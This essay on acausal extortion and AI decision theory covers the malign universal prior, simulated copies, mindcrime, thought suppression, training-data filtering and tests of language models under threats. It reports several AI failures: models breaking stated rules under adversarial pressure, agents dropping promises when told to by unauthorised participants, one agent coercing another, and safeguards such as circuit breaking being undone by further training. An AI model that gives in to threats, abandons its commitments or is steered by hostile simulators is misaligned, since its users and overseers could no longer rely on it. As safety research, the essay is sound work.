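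An agent that updates can reach the same answer by multiplying its one-in-a-million chance of being real by a billion units, which gives 1,000, and comparing this with the 10 units it could gain as a copy. But updateless choice can also remove the superintelligence's reason to run copies. The superintelligence runs them only to change what the real AI does, so it has no reason to run them if it predicts that the AI's policy is to act as if it were real, just as an extorter has no reason to threaten someone known to refuse.

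But this calculation assumes that the AI already knows what it values. An AI that learns its values by observing people could learn the wrong ones in a simulation if the superintelligence filled it with false humans who share the superintelligence's goals. The AI might adopt the policy of learning from whoever it meets, as if it were outside any simulation. Its simulated copies would then learn false values, but the real AI would meet real people and learn the right ones. But its designers would have to define exactly which of its hypotheses count as simulations, and nobody knows how to do this for an AI that considers a very wide range of possible worlds.

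Two commenters under Wyeth's post disagreed about whether any decision theory could help. One said he would refuse to do what the simulators wanted, because they would try to influence his beliefs only if this changed what he did. The other replied that the AI needs beliefs to work out what situation it is in, and that beliefs planted by simulators would look like any others. The AI might suddenly predict that most of its options lead to disaster, with no sign that anyone had caused the prediction.

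The second commenter has the better argument in such a case. A rule of choice can discount a manipulator that the agent has recognised, but it still relies on the agent's predictions, which the manipulation has already changed.

### The simplest-program prior

Updateless choice depends heavily on the prior, so it matters whether the prior itself could favour hostile agents. In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior might favour them.

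The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where some data came from, and gives shorter programs more weight. The weight it gives to a string of data x is

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p that outputs x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Ten extra bits cut a program's weight by a factor of 1,024. How long the program takes to run makes no difference. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal of prediction.

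Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains Christiano's argument with the example of predicting what someone will type next. One program simulates our universe from the beginning and then picks out that person's keyboard. Another simulates a simpler universe, where intelligent beings evolve, simulate our universe and output what the person types. The second program may be shorter, even though it is more roundabout, because the beings find the keyboard themselves and the program does not have to specify where it is.

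Xu compares this to a programming language in which you have to type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in it is to repeat letters only for a single command that runs ordinary code, then write the rest normally. The program would then lose any safety features of the awkward language.

The beings in the simpler universe might want to influence ours. They could predict accurately for a long time, while their program gains weight as its rivals make mistakes, then give a false prediction when someone is about to make an important decision. One objection is that a program that starts honest and later turns hostile must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu answers that nobody has to write the betrayal into the program, because the beings would think of it themselves.

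Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with such beings in it, compared with about a million bytes for everything we would have observed by the time we made an important decision. But an honest program has to account for the same million bytes, so what matters is whether it is shorter than the program containing these beings.

The beings can save some length by ignoring cases they don't care about. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases saves 30 to 40 bits. By these figures, the roundabout program has the advantage only if everything extra it must specify takes fewer bits than that. Christiano says that if the beings tried this with a probability of only 1 percent, they would lose about 7 bits. He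 considers that a small loss, but it is around a fifth of the saving.

### Can the beings find the controls?

Some objections concern what the beings could know. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) notes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the beings live inside a computer program, so they cannot calculate the prior they are trying to influence or simulate anyone who uses it. They could study people who use a practical approximation. But a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it makes a prediction is extremely slow. The beings could therefore influence only the ideal prior, whose use they could not understand.

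A commenter replied with the example of a government that consults ten experts. One expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and use that guess to gain influence, without building a copy of the government. The blogger answered that rough guesses are not always good enough. In some physical problems, a very small change to an idealised system makes it behave completely differently, and a prior that contains beings reasoning about that same prior may be similarly sensitive.

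Another critic, in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, argues that the beings could not tell which events in their universe the program outputs. The critic describes a simple machine with 80 instructions for producing output, each of which could be any of three things, so the beings would have to choose among 3⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities. Christiano answers that the beings could send the same message in many ways at once, for example through the most energetic events in their universe, without finding the right possibility. Their rival is a program that reads the data from one particular camera on Earth, which also needs a very specific rule for producing output. He thinks far more rules would pick up one of the beings' messages than would pick up the camera.

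The critic was not persuaded that sensible beings would spend resources on something so unlikely to succeed. Settling the matter would require estimating how much weight each kind of rule receives, and neither side has done this.

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument and now partly accepts it. He had thought that if the Solomonoff prior gives substantial weight to a simulation, we should too. He changed his mind because the prior does not assume that the predictor is running on a computer. The data might come from inside a star or a dust cloud, so a program that models the real world directly needs extra bits to specify that the sensor is on a robot. Simulators interested only in decision-makers avoid most of these extra bits.

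He still lists many obstacles. The simple universe has to produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late moment may take too many bits. The beings must care a great deal about influencing other universes, have enormous computing power and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

### What this means for real AI systems

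The danger may not depend on the Solomonoff prior, which no real AI uses. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an honest Oracle, an AI that predicts what people will observe after each decision they might make. The people ask it whether to accept an alien civilisation's territorial demands. If the Oracle expects the aliens to run many simulations of this moment, its honest prediction may be whatever the aliens would choose to show it. This is the copies problem again, and it requires only that an AI take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation.

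It is also unclear how much we can learn about real systems from the Solomonoff prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that it fails to meet two plausible requirements for a universal predictor, and questions its value as an ideal for machine learning. He also notes that researchers have recently revived it as a possible part of the explanation of why deep learning works. If that is right, Christiano's argument might become more relevant to AI systems, but it would still have to hold for trained predictors as well as ideal ones.

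Updateless choice could make a bad prior more dangerous. In *Pitfalls of building UDT agents*, also from 2025, Wyeth objects that an updateless agent makes sacrifices in our universe for the sake of other universes that its designers know are not real. Like the agent in Demski's Lizard World example, it never lowers the weight it gives these universes. Wyeth calls such an agent "malign in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior".

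He recommends building AIs that keep updating at least until they know more than we do. A person who wants to be updateless should start from her recent beliefs, perhaps including everything she knows today. This would avoid most of the problem, because someone who already knows which universe she lives in does not have to bargain with agents in imaginary ones. But until an AI built to keep updating became updateless, it would lack the protection from extorters that updateless choice is supposed to give.

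### A hostile mind inside the model

A predictor can model another mind roughly or in detail. A chess player who thinks "she likes to attack" has a rough model of the opponent. A computer that predicts a rival chess program by running it has a detailed model that does its own thinking. Only the detailed kind could influence the system that runs it, because a rough description makes no plans.

The danger is that the system relies on what the model produces. If the modelled mind is hostile and realises that it is inside a model, it can choose its output to affect the system. A refusal policy does not help if the output does harm before the system decides anything about it, just as a vow to ignore ransom demands does not protect someone from a poisoned envelope.

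The required level of detail makes this unlikely to happen by accident. Predicting a superintelligence exactly would take at least as much computing power as the superintelligence uses for the same thoughts, so a weaker AI could run only a simplified version. That version would then have to understand its situation and find a weakness in its host. Real predictors rarely use the best methods, but one commenter under nostalgebraist's post adds that a predictor that did would be safe, because a mind hidden inside it could gain influence only by predicting more efficiently than the methods around it.

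Christiano was not concerned about this danger, and nobody has shown that it could happen with a model of a distant superintelligence. It is unlikely on present evidence, but its probability is hard to estimate for future AI systems.

### Harm to the minds being modelled

Mindcrime, a term suggested by Nick Bostrom, is different because the victims are the modelled beings. Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes several ways it could occur. An AI might find that the best way to predict people is to use models so detailed that they are people. It might simulate alien civilisations that it thinks could be simulating it, and create conscious aliens in the process. Parts of the AI that are not involved in predicting anyone could also be conscious.

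An inaccurate model of a particular woman could still be a person, though not the same person as her. The model may not need to include every brain cell to be a person, and one that represents a whole range of people she might be could perhaps still be conscious. But an efficient AI might make good predictions without simulating any individual in detail.

The likelihood of mindcrime depends on whether computer programs can be conscious and, if so, which ones are. Researchers have not agreed on an answer to either question. The risk is hard to dismiss because an AI that compared many possible versions of each person could create far more minds than there are people on Earth, and it might end each one as soon as it had its prediction.

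An AI's policy on threats makes no difference to any of this. Updateless choice could prevent mindcrime only if the AI cared about the beings in its models and its best policy was therefore not to create them, which would be a reason not to model. Refusing threats may still leave a victim. If the extorter in the extortion game predicts what its victim will do by running a conscious simulation of her, the simulated woman receives the threat, even though the real woman never does because she is known to refuse.

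### Distress

No policy towards extorters can undo the distress someone has already suffered from thinking about such scenarios. Deciding never to give in may comfort her if she trusts the argument that refusers are not worth threatening. If she doesn't, she may worry about whether she would keep to her decision. She may also worry that she is in a simulation, which a vow to refuse threats would not resolve.

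Distress is the only harm in this section that people have reported happening, and it requires the least detail. A vague idea of a hostile AI is enough to cause it, even if no such AI ever exists.

The table below compares the three defences, assuming that an agent that tries not to model dangerous minds succeeds. The first row covers an ordinary case of acausal extortion.

| Harm | Not modelling | Updateless choice | Refusal policy |
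|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal extortion by an agent that predicts well | **Covered:** the threat never reaches the victim | **Covered:** the best policy is to refuse, so threats gain nothing | **Covered:** threats gain nothing |
| False beliefs caused by simulated copies | **Covered:** the AI never considers who might run copies | **Partly covered:** the AI can act as if it were real, but may learn false values | **Not covered:** nobody makes a threat |
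| Hostile agents favoured by the simplest-program prior | **Not covered:** the prior includes every program, so it cannot leave them out | **Not covered:** the agent never stops relying on the prior | **Not covered:** the harm comes through predictions |
| Influence from a modelled mind | **Covered:** there is no model to cause harm | **Not covered:** harm can occur before any choice | **Not covered:** harm can occur before any choice |
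| Mindcrime | **Partly covered:** other parts of the AI might be conscious | **Not covered:** unless the best policy is not to model | **Not covered:** the victims are inside the model |
| Distress | **Covered:** the person never has the thought | **Partly covered:** it may reassure those who trust it | **Partly covered:** it may reassure those who trust it |

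## Whether ignorance or commitment can be achieved in practice

Not thinking about dangerous minds would prevent more kinds of harm than any decision rule, but only for an agent that can keep it up. Updateless choice and refusal policies also fail if the agent drops them when a threat arrives. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how well people can control their thoughts. Tests of how language models respond to predictors and threats are much newer.

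### Trying not to think of something

In 1987, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, divided 34 students into two groups. One group spent five minutes saying whatever came to mind while trying not to think of a white bear, then five minutes trying to think of one. The other group did this in the opposite order. Everyone rang a bell whenever the bear came to mind. On average, the students mentioned or signalled it this many times:

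| | While trying not to think of it | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Group that suppressed first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Group that suppressed second | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Even while trying not to think of the bear, students thought of it more than once a minute. Those who had suppressed it then thought of it about a third more often than those who had not, which psychologists call a rebound. In a second experiment, the rebound was smaller when the experimenters gave students something specific to think about instead.

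The rebound that made the experiment famous seems to be small. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 31 studies of this kind. The rebound, measured as the difference between two groups' averages, was 0.19 standard deviations. It was not clearly different from zero once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish small studies with large effects.

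How well people suppressed a thought depended on what else they had to do. With no other task, people trying to avoid a thought had it much less than people trying to concentrate on it (an effect size of −1.38). If scores follow a bell curve, the average suppressor had the thought less than about 92 percent of the concentrators did. When people also had to memorise numbers, work against the clock or bear pain, the effect reversed to +0.34, and the average suppressor had the thought more than about 63 percent of the concentrators did.

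*The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a review, reports that suppression works until people have too much else to deal with. This pattern holds even when they are compared with people who may think about anything, which seems a harder test than comparing them with people who are concentrating on the thought. Stress also counts as a load, so someone lying awake in fear of a distant superintelligence is in a bad position to suppress the thought.

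Practising suppression may help with fears. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023), people practised suppressing their own fears. The strongest fears lost the most vividness immediately afterwards, and there was no rebound three months later. By then, however, these fears had faded no more than fears the same people had not practised suppressing. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, a 2001 meta-analysis, found no larger rebound in people with clinical diagnoses, but few of its studies included such people.

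Part of the uncertainty comes from the instruction, which does not specify a method. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* points out that someone told to "try not to think" of a bear might blank out her mind, hum a tune, daydream or picture a pink elephant, and that some of these methods work better than others.

The white-bear test is also stricter than the one a potential victim of acausal extortion faces. A student fails as soon as the bear comes to mind, but a person can remember that some AI might threaten her without working out what it wants, what it would do to those who refuse, or how it would predict her. She can stop at any of these steps. Suppression is therefore more promising as a way to avoid modelling an extorter than as a way to stop worrying about one.

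### Recognising a forbidden thought

To suppress a thought, a person has to plan to suppress it, and the plan contains the thought. Wegner and colleagues noticed this problem, which practice can't remove.

With extortion, she can partly avoid this by describing the forbidden thought in general terms. "Don't work out what a distant agent would threaten" mentions a threat without specifying one. But a description this broad also rules out a lot of harmless thinking, including most of the work of a hostage negotiator or crime novelist. A narrower description would miss new versions of the idea, and she would have to think in more detail about what to avoid in order to write it.

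A person who relies on ignorance also has to recognise the danger in the first few steps of an argument, before she understands where it leads. With a refusal policy, she can finish the argument, see that it is a threat and then refuse. She can still mistake an offer for a threat, but refusal is easier to apply, provided she can keep to it.

### Whether people can bind themselves

Anyone who resolves never to give in to threats can later change her mind. When a threat arrives, she may reason that her resolution was meant to prevent threats and has failed, so she has nothing to gain by keeping it. Having made the resolution gives her no reason to reject this argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats even a resolution to follow updateless choice as a commitment, so a person who adopts it has the same problem.

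People do keep some promises to themselves. Pride, guilt and a sense of honour make it unpleasant to break one, and someone who gives in once may find it harder to trust her own resolutions afterwards. But she has less reason to protect that trust if she does not expect to survive, as in MacAskill's example of the bomb, and pride may not outweigh the threat of a very large loss.

She could instead sign a contract that penalises her for giving in. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested such a contract with smokers in the Philippines (*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, 2010). They offered smokers a savings account whose balance would go to charity if the smoker failed a urine test six months later. Only 11 percent of those offered the account signed up. Smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the difference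 remained in surprise tests at 12 months. If the contract helped only the people who signed it, it led about one signer in four to quit.

This is encouraging for those who sign, but most people declined. The contract also depended on a test for nicotine. A contract against acausal extortion would be harder to write, because someone could give in by changing what she works on or where she sends money, and say that she had other reasons. An ordinary person also can't deposit enough money to outweigh a threat of torture.

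Refusing a distant extorter takes much less willpower than quitting smoking, which means resisting a craving every day. Complying with an imagined future AI might take years of helping to build it, while refusing only requires someone to go on with her life. Laziness and distraction therefore make her more likely to keep refusing. An ordinary blackmailer is harder to refuse because he has a deadline and a visible means of doing harm, complying may take only one payment, and she has to keep her resolution when the pressure is greatest.

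Ignorance may also need a binding device, because a person who decides not to read about the basilisk can look it up the next day. The Copenhagen bargainers could not reverse their choice to stay ignorant.

### Keeping knowledge out of a language model

A language model learns much of what a behaviorist AI is not supposed to know. It is trained to predict text that people wrote, including thrillers, news reports of kidnappings and forum posts about decision theory. To predict the next line of a blackmailer's letter well, it has to learn something about blackmailers. Both designs for a behaviorist AI assume that the builders can decide which minds the system may model, but this training gives a model broad knowledge of people before anyone has made that decision.

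Many jobs people give these systems also require such knowledge, because negotiating a price, teaching a child or drafting a complaint involves anticipating how someone will react. The test Arbital describes for a behaviorist AI, which checks for attempts to model humans, would flag almost everything a language model reads.

A capable AI might think of aliens or extortion even if it had never read about them, as Yudkowsky admitted with his example of the Fermi paradox.

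The best evidence that developers can make a model ignorant of something comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons before training. They searched every document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, they dropped the 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage of training that contained at least two of these terms. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

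O'Brien and colleagues trained models on the filtered data, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. These models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, but the models were still resistant to relearning it after 10,000 training steps.

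Unlearning, which removes knowledge from a finished model, has been much less durable than filtering the training data. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues write that further training can consistently undo existing safeguards of this general type within several hundred steps or fewer. Their filtered models resisted such training more than ten times as long as the models with other safeguards that they used for comparison.

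Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods work better together. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

These results concern hazardous technical knowledge, and there are good reasons to expect that it would be harder to keep a model ignorant of how minds work. One test question is about which mutations appeared when a strain of bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Scientists had to find that out in a laboratory, and a model could not easily deduce it. But a model could work out extortion from the facts that agents want things and can predict one another. There is also no short list of terms for identifying text about minds, since nearly all text that people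 write reveals something about how they think.

Filtering's weakness against information supplied later also matters here, because an extorter's message would supply what the filter had removed. In acausal extortion, the model's own reasoning would supply it.

A narrower filter is more realistic. Discussions of acausal extortion are rare and use unusual words, so developers could remove most of them without losing much else. The model would then start without a ready-made argument for giving in to distant agents, but also without the arguments for refusing, which appear in the same discussions. It would have to work those out itself if it ever thought of the threat.

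Developers may be able to give an AI certain knowledge only when it needs it. In July 2026, Anthropic published work on confining dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a language model, which developers can switch on or off. In principle, this would suit an AI that needed to understand extortion for only some jobs. But nobody has shown that it works for knowledge of other minds, which is connected to many other subjects.

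### How language models choose when someone predicts them

Newcomb's problem is the usual test of how an agent responds to being predicted. A predictor offers a player an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take just that box. A player who considers only what her act can cause takes both boxes, because their contents are already fixed. An updateless player takes only the closed box ("one-boxing"), because players with that policy usually get the million.

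Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors created a dataset of Newcomb-like problems in 2024. They found that more capable models with a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to one-box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal essay from early 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the dataset as having 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Random guessing would score 40 percent on the 407 questions.

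Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that by August 2026 the AI model Claude Fable 5 was answering 98 percent of these questions correctly. They wrote most of the questions from scratch, so a model could not have done this well just by memorising familiar puzzles. The test measures a narrow skill, though. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that, in its informal experience, current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even with a lot of explanation.

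Knowing what a theory recommends is different from acting on it. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model its author asked would take one box. The author's pilot tests suggested that models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to take one box, although the reasoning is similar.

The 2026 essay repeated the Newcomb test with seven newer models, and all of them one-boxed. When the essay reduced the million to $1,001, two of the seven, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. They may still have been following a consistent rule. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxers now average about $991 and two-boxers about $1,010, so the updateless policy is also to take both. Grok, also one of the seven, did the same calculation and still chose one box.

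One-boxing is also poor evidence that a model would refuse a threat. Evidential decision theory, the rule of picking the act that would be the best news, recommends one-boxing, but it also recommends paying in the termite example and in Mechanical Blackmail. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, collected 5,760 answers from 15 models on 64 problems. On average, the models supported evidential decision theory 84 percent of the time. If they also followed it when blackmailed, they would pay despite one-boxing.

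The 2026 essay gives some evidence for a different rule. It describes a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. A simple evidential agent would not smoke, because smoking would be bad news about its genes. All the models that answered chose to smoke, as an agent following functional decision theory would. But the tests were informal, and all the models could have read about this puzzle during training. A better test for extortion would use unfamiliar questions about blackmail and vary whether the blackmailer had predicted the model's answer.

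Developers could also change a model's rule without meaning to. Suppose they train it on a game against copies of itself, in which each copy earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both betray. If only one betrays, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. If a share x of the copies cooperate, a cooperator earns 2x − 1 on average and a betrayer earns 2x. Betrayers always average one point more, so training that rewards above-average results favours betrayal until every copy betrays and earns nothing. A model that learned from this to treat other agents' choices as fixed might treat a threat it had already received the same way, and give in.

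### Stating a policy and keeping it under pressure

An extorter learns little from an AI's promise to refuse if the AI would promise anything. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a test in which agents stated how firmly they would comply with their rules before being pressured to break them. Another AI system rated the statements from 1 to 5, and all scored at least 4. Under pressure, Gemma broke its commitment in 2.9 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5 percent and GLM in 6.2 percent. The statements were all about equally firm, so they could not show which model would break its commitment more often.

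*BMMS* (2026) found much larger failures when it measured how well models follow a developer's written rules as requests become more adversarial. Two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, did no worse on average under pressure, but they kept only 59.2 and 57.7 percent of the rules at every level. The older GPT-4o kept 28 percent and Gemini Flash 15.6 percent. An average can therefore hide the weak points that an extorter would look for.

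Commitments can also fail without any threat. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), agents made promises in a group chat, and a participant with no right to release them sometimes told them to drop a promise. When the participant did this directly, gpt-6.1-sol responded correctly in only 17 percent of cases. With a written policy on this, it did so in 83 percent. Llama forgot 61 percent of its promises after a short gap, even when nobody had interfered. An extorter might not need to threaten such an agent, since it could ask the agent to abandon its refusal policy or wait until the agent forgot it.

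Some models treat threats as irrelevant, at least in what they write. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tried to coerce another into approving something that the other was assessing. When targets rejected the request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 percent of the time and said 77 percent of the time that it had no bearing on their assessment. In messages approving the request, 71 sentences mentioned the threats or their consequences, and none gave them as a reason to approve. This last finding is limited evidence that the threats had no effect, because a model that gave in to one might explain its decision in some other way.

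A commitment that occasionally fails can still deter. In the extortion game, an extorter profits only if the victim pays more than one time in 11, or about 9 percent. If GLM's 6.2 percent applied there, the extorter would lose about 0.3 per threat on average. But a threat between AIs might be an automated message that takes little effort to send. If the extorter lost 0.1 instead of 1 when a threat failed, threats would be profitable whenever the victim gave in more than about 1 percent of the time, and all three models would exceed that rate. Repetition also makes failure more likely, since an agent that breaks its commitment 2.9 percent of the time is more likely than not to break it at least once in 24 attempts, if each attempt is independent.

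The most direct attempt to train a response to threats gave language models a surrogate goal rather than training them to refuse. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user, for example by planning to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. In the surrogate version, the threatener would burn the $100 instead, and the model was supposed to give in as often as it would to the original threat.

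Simply telling a model to treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the message as the ordinary threat that the surrogate stands for. Then, in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogates, it decides whether to give in. The procedure also interfered least with the model's other behaviour.

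The fresh conversation matters because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues hide that fact from the model for a single decision, so the procedure uses a small amount of ignorance to carry out a commitment. This is far easier than keeping a model ignorant of other minds, because the designers know which fact to hide and when. The designers still have to convince the threatener that the model will behave this way. The tests also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing.
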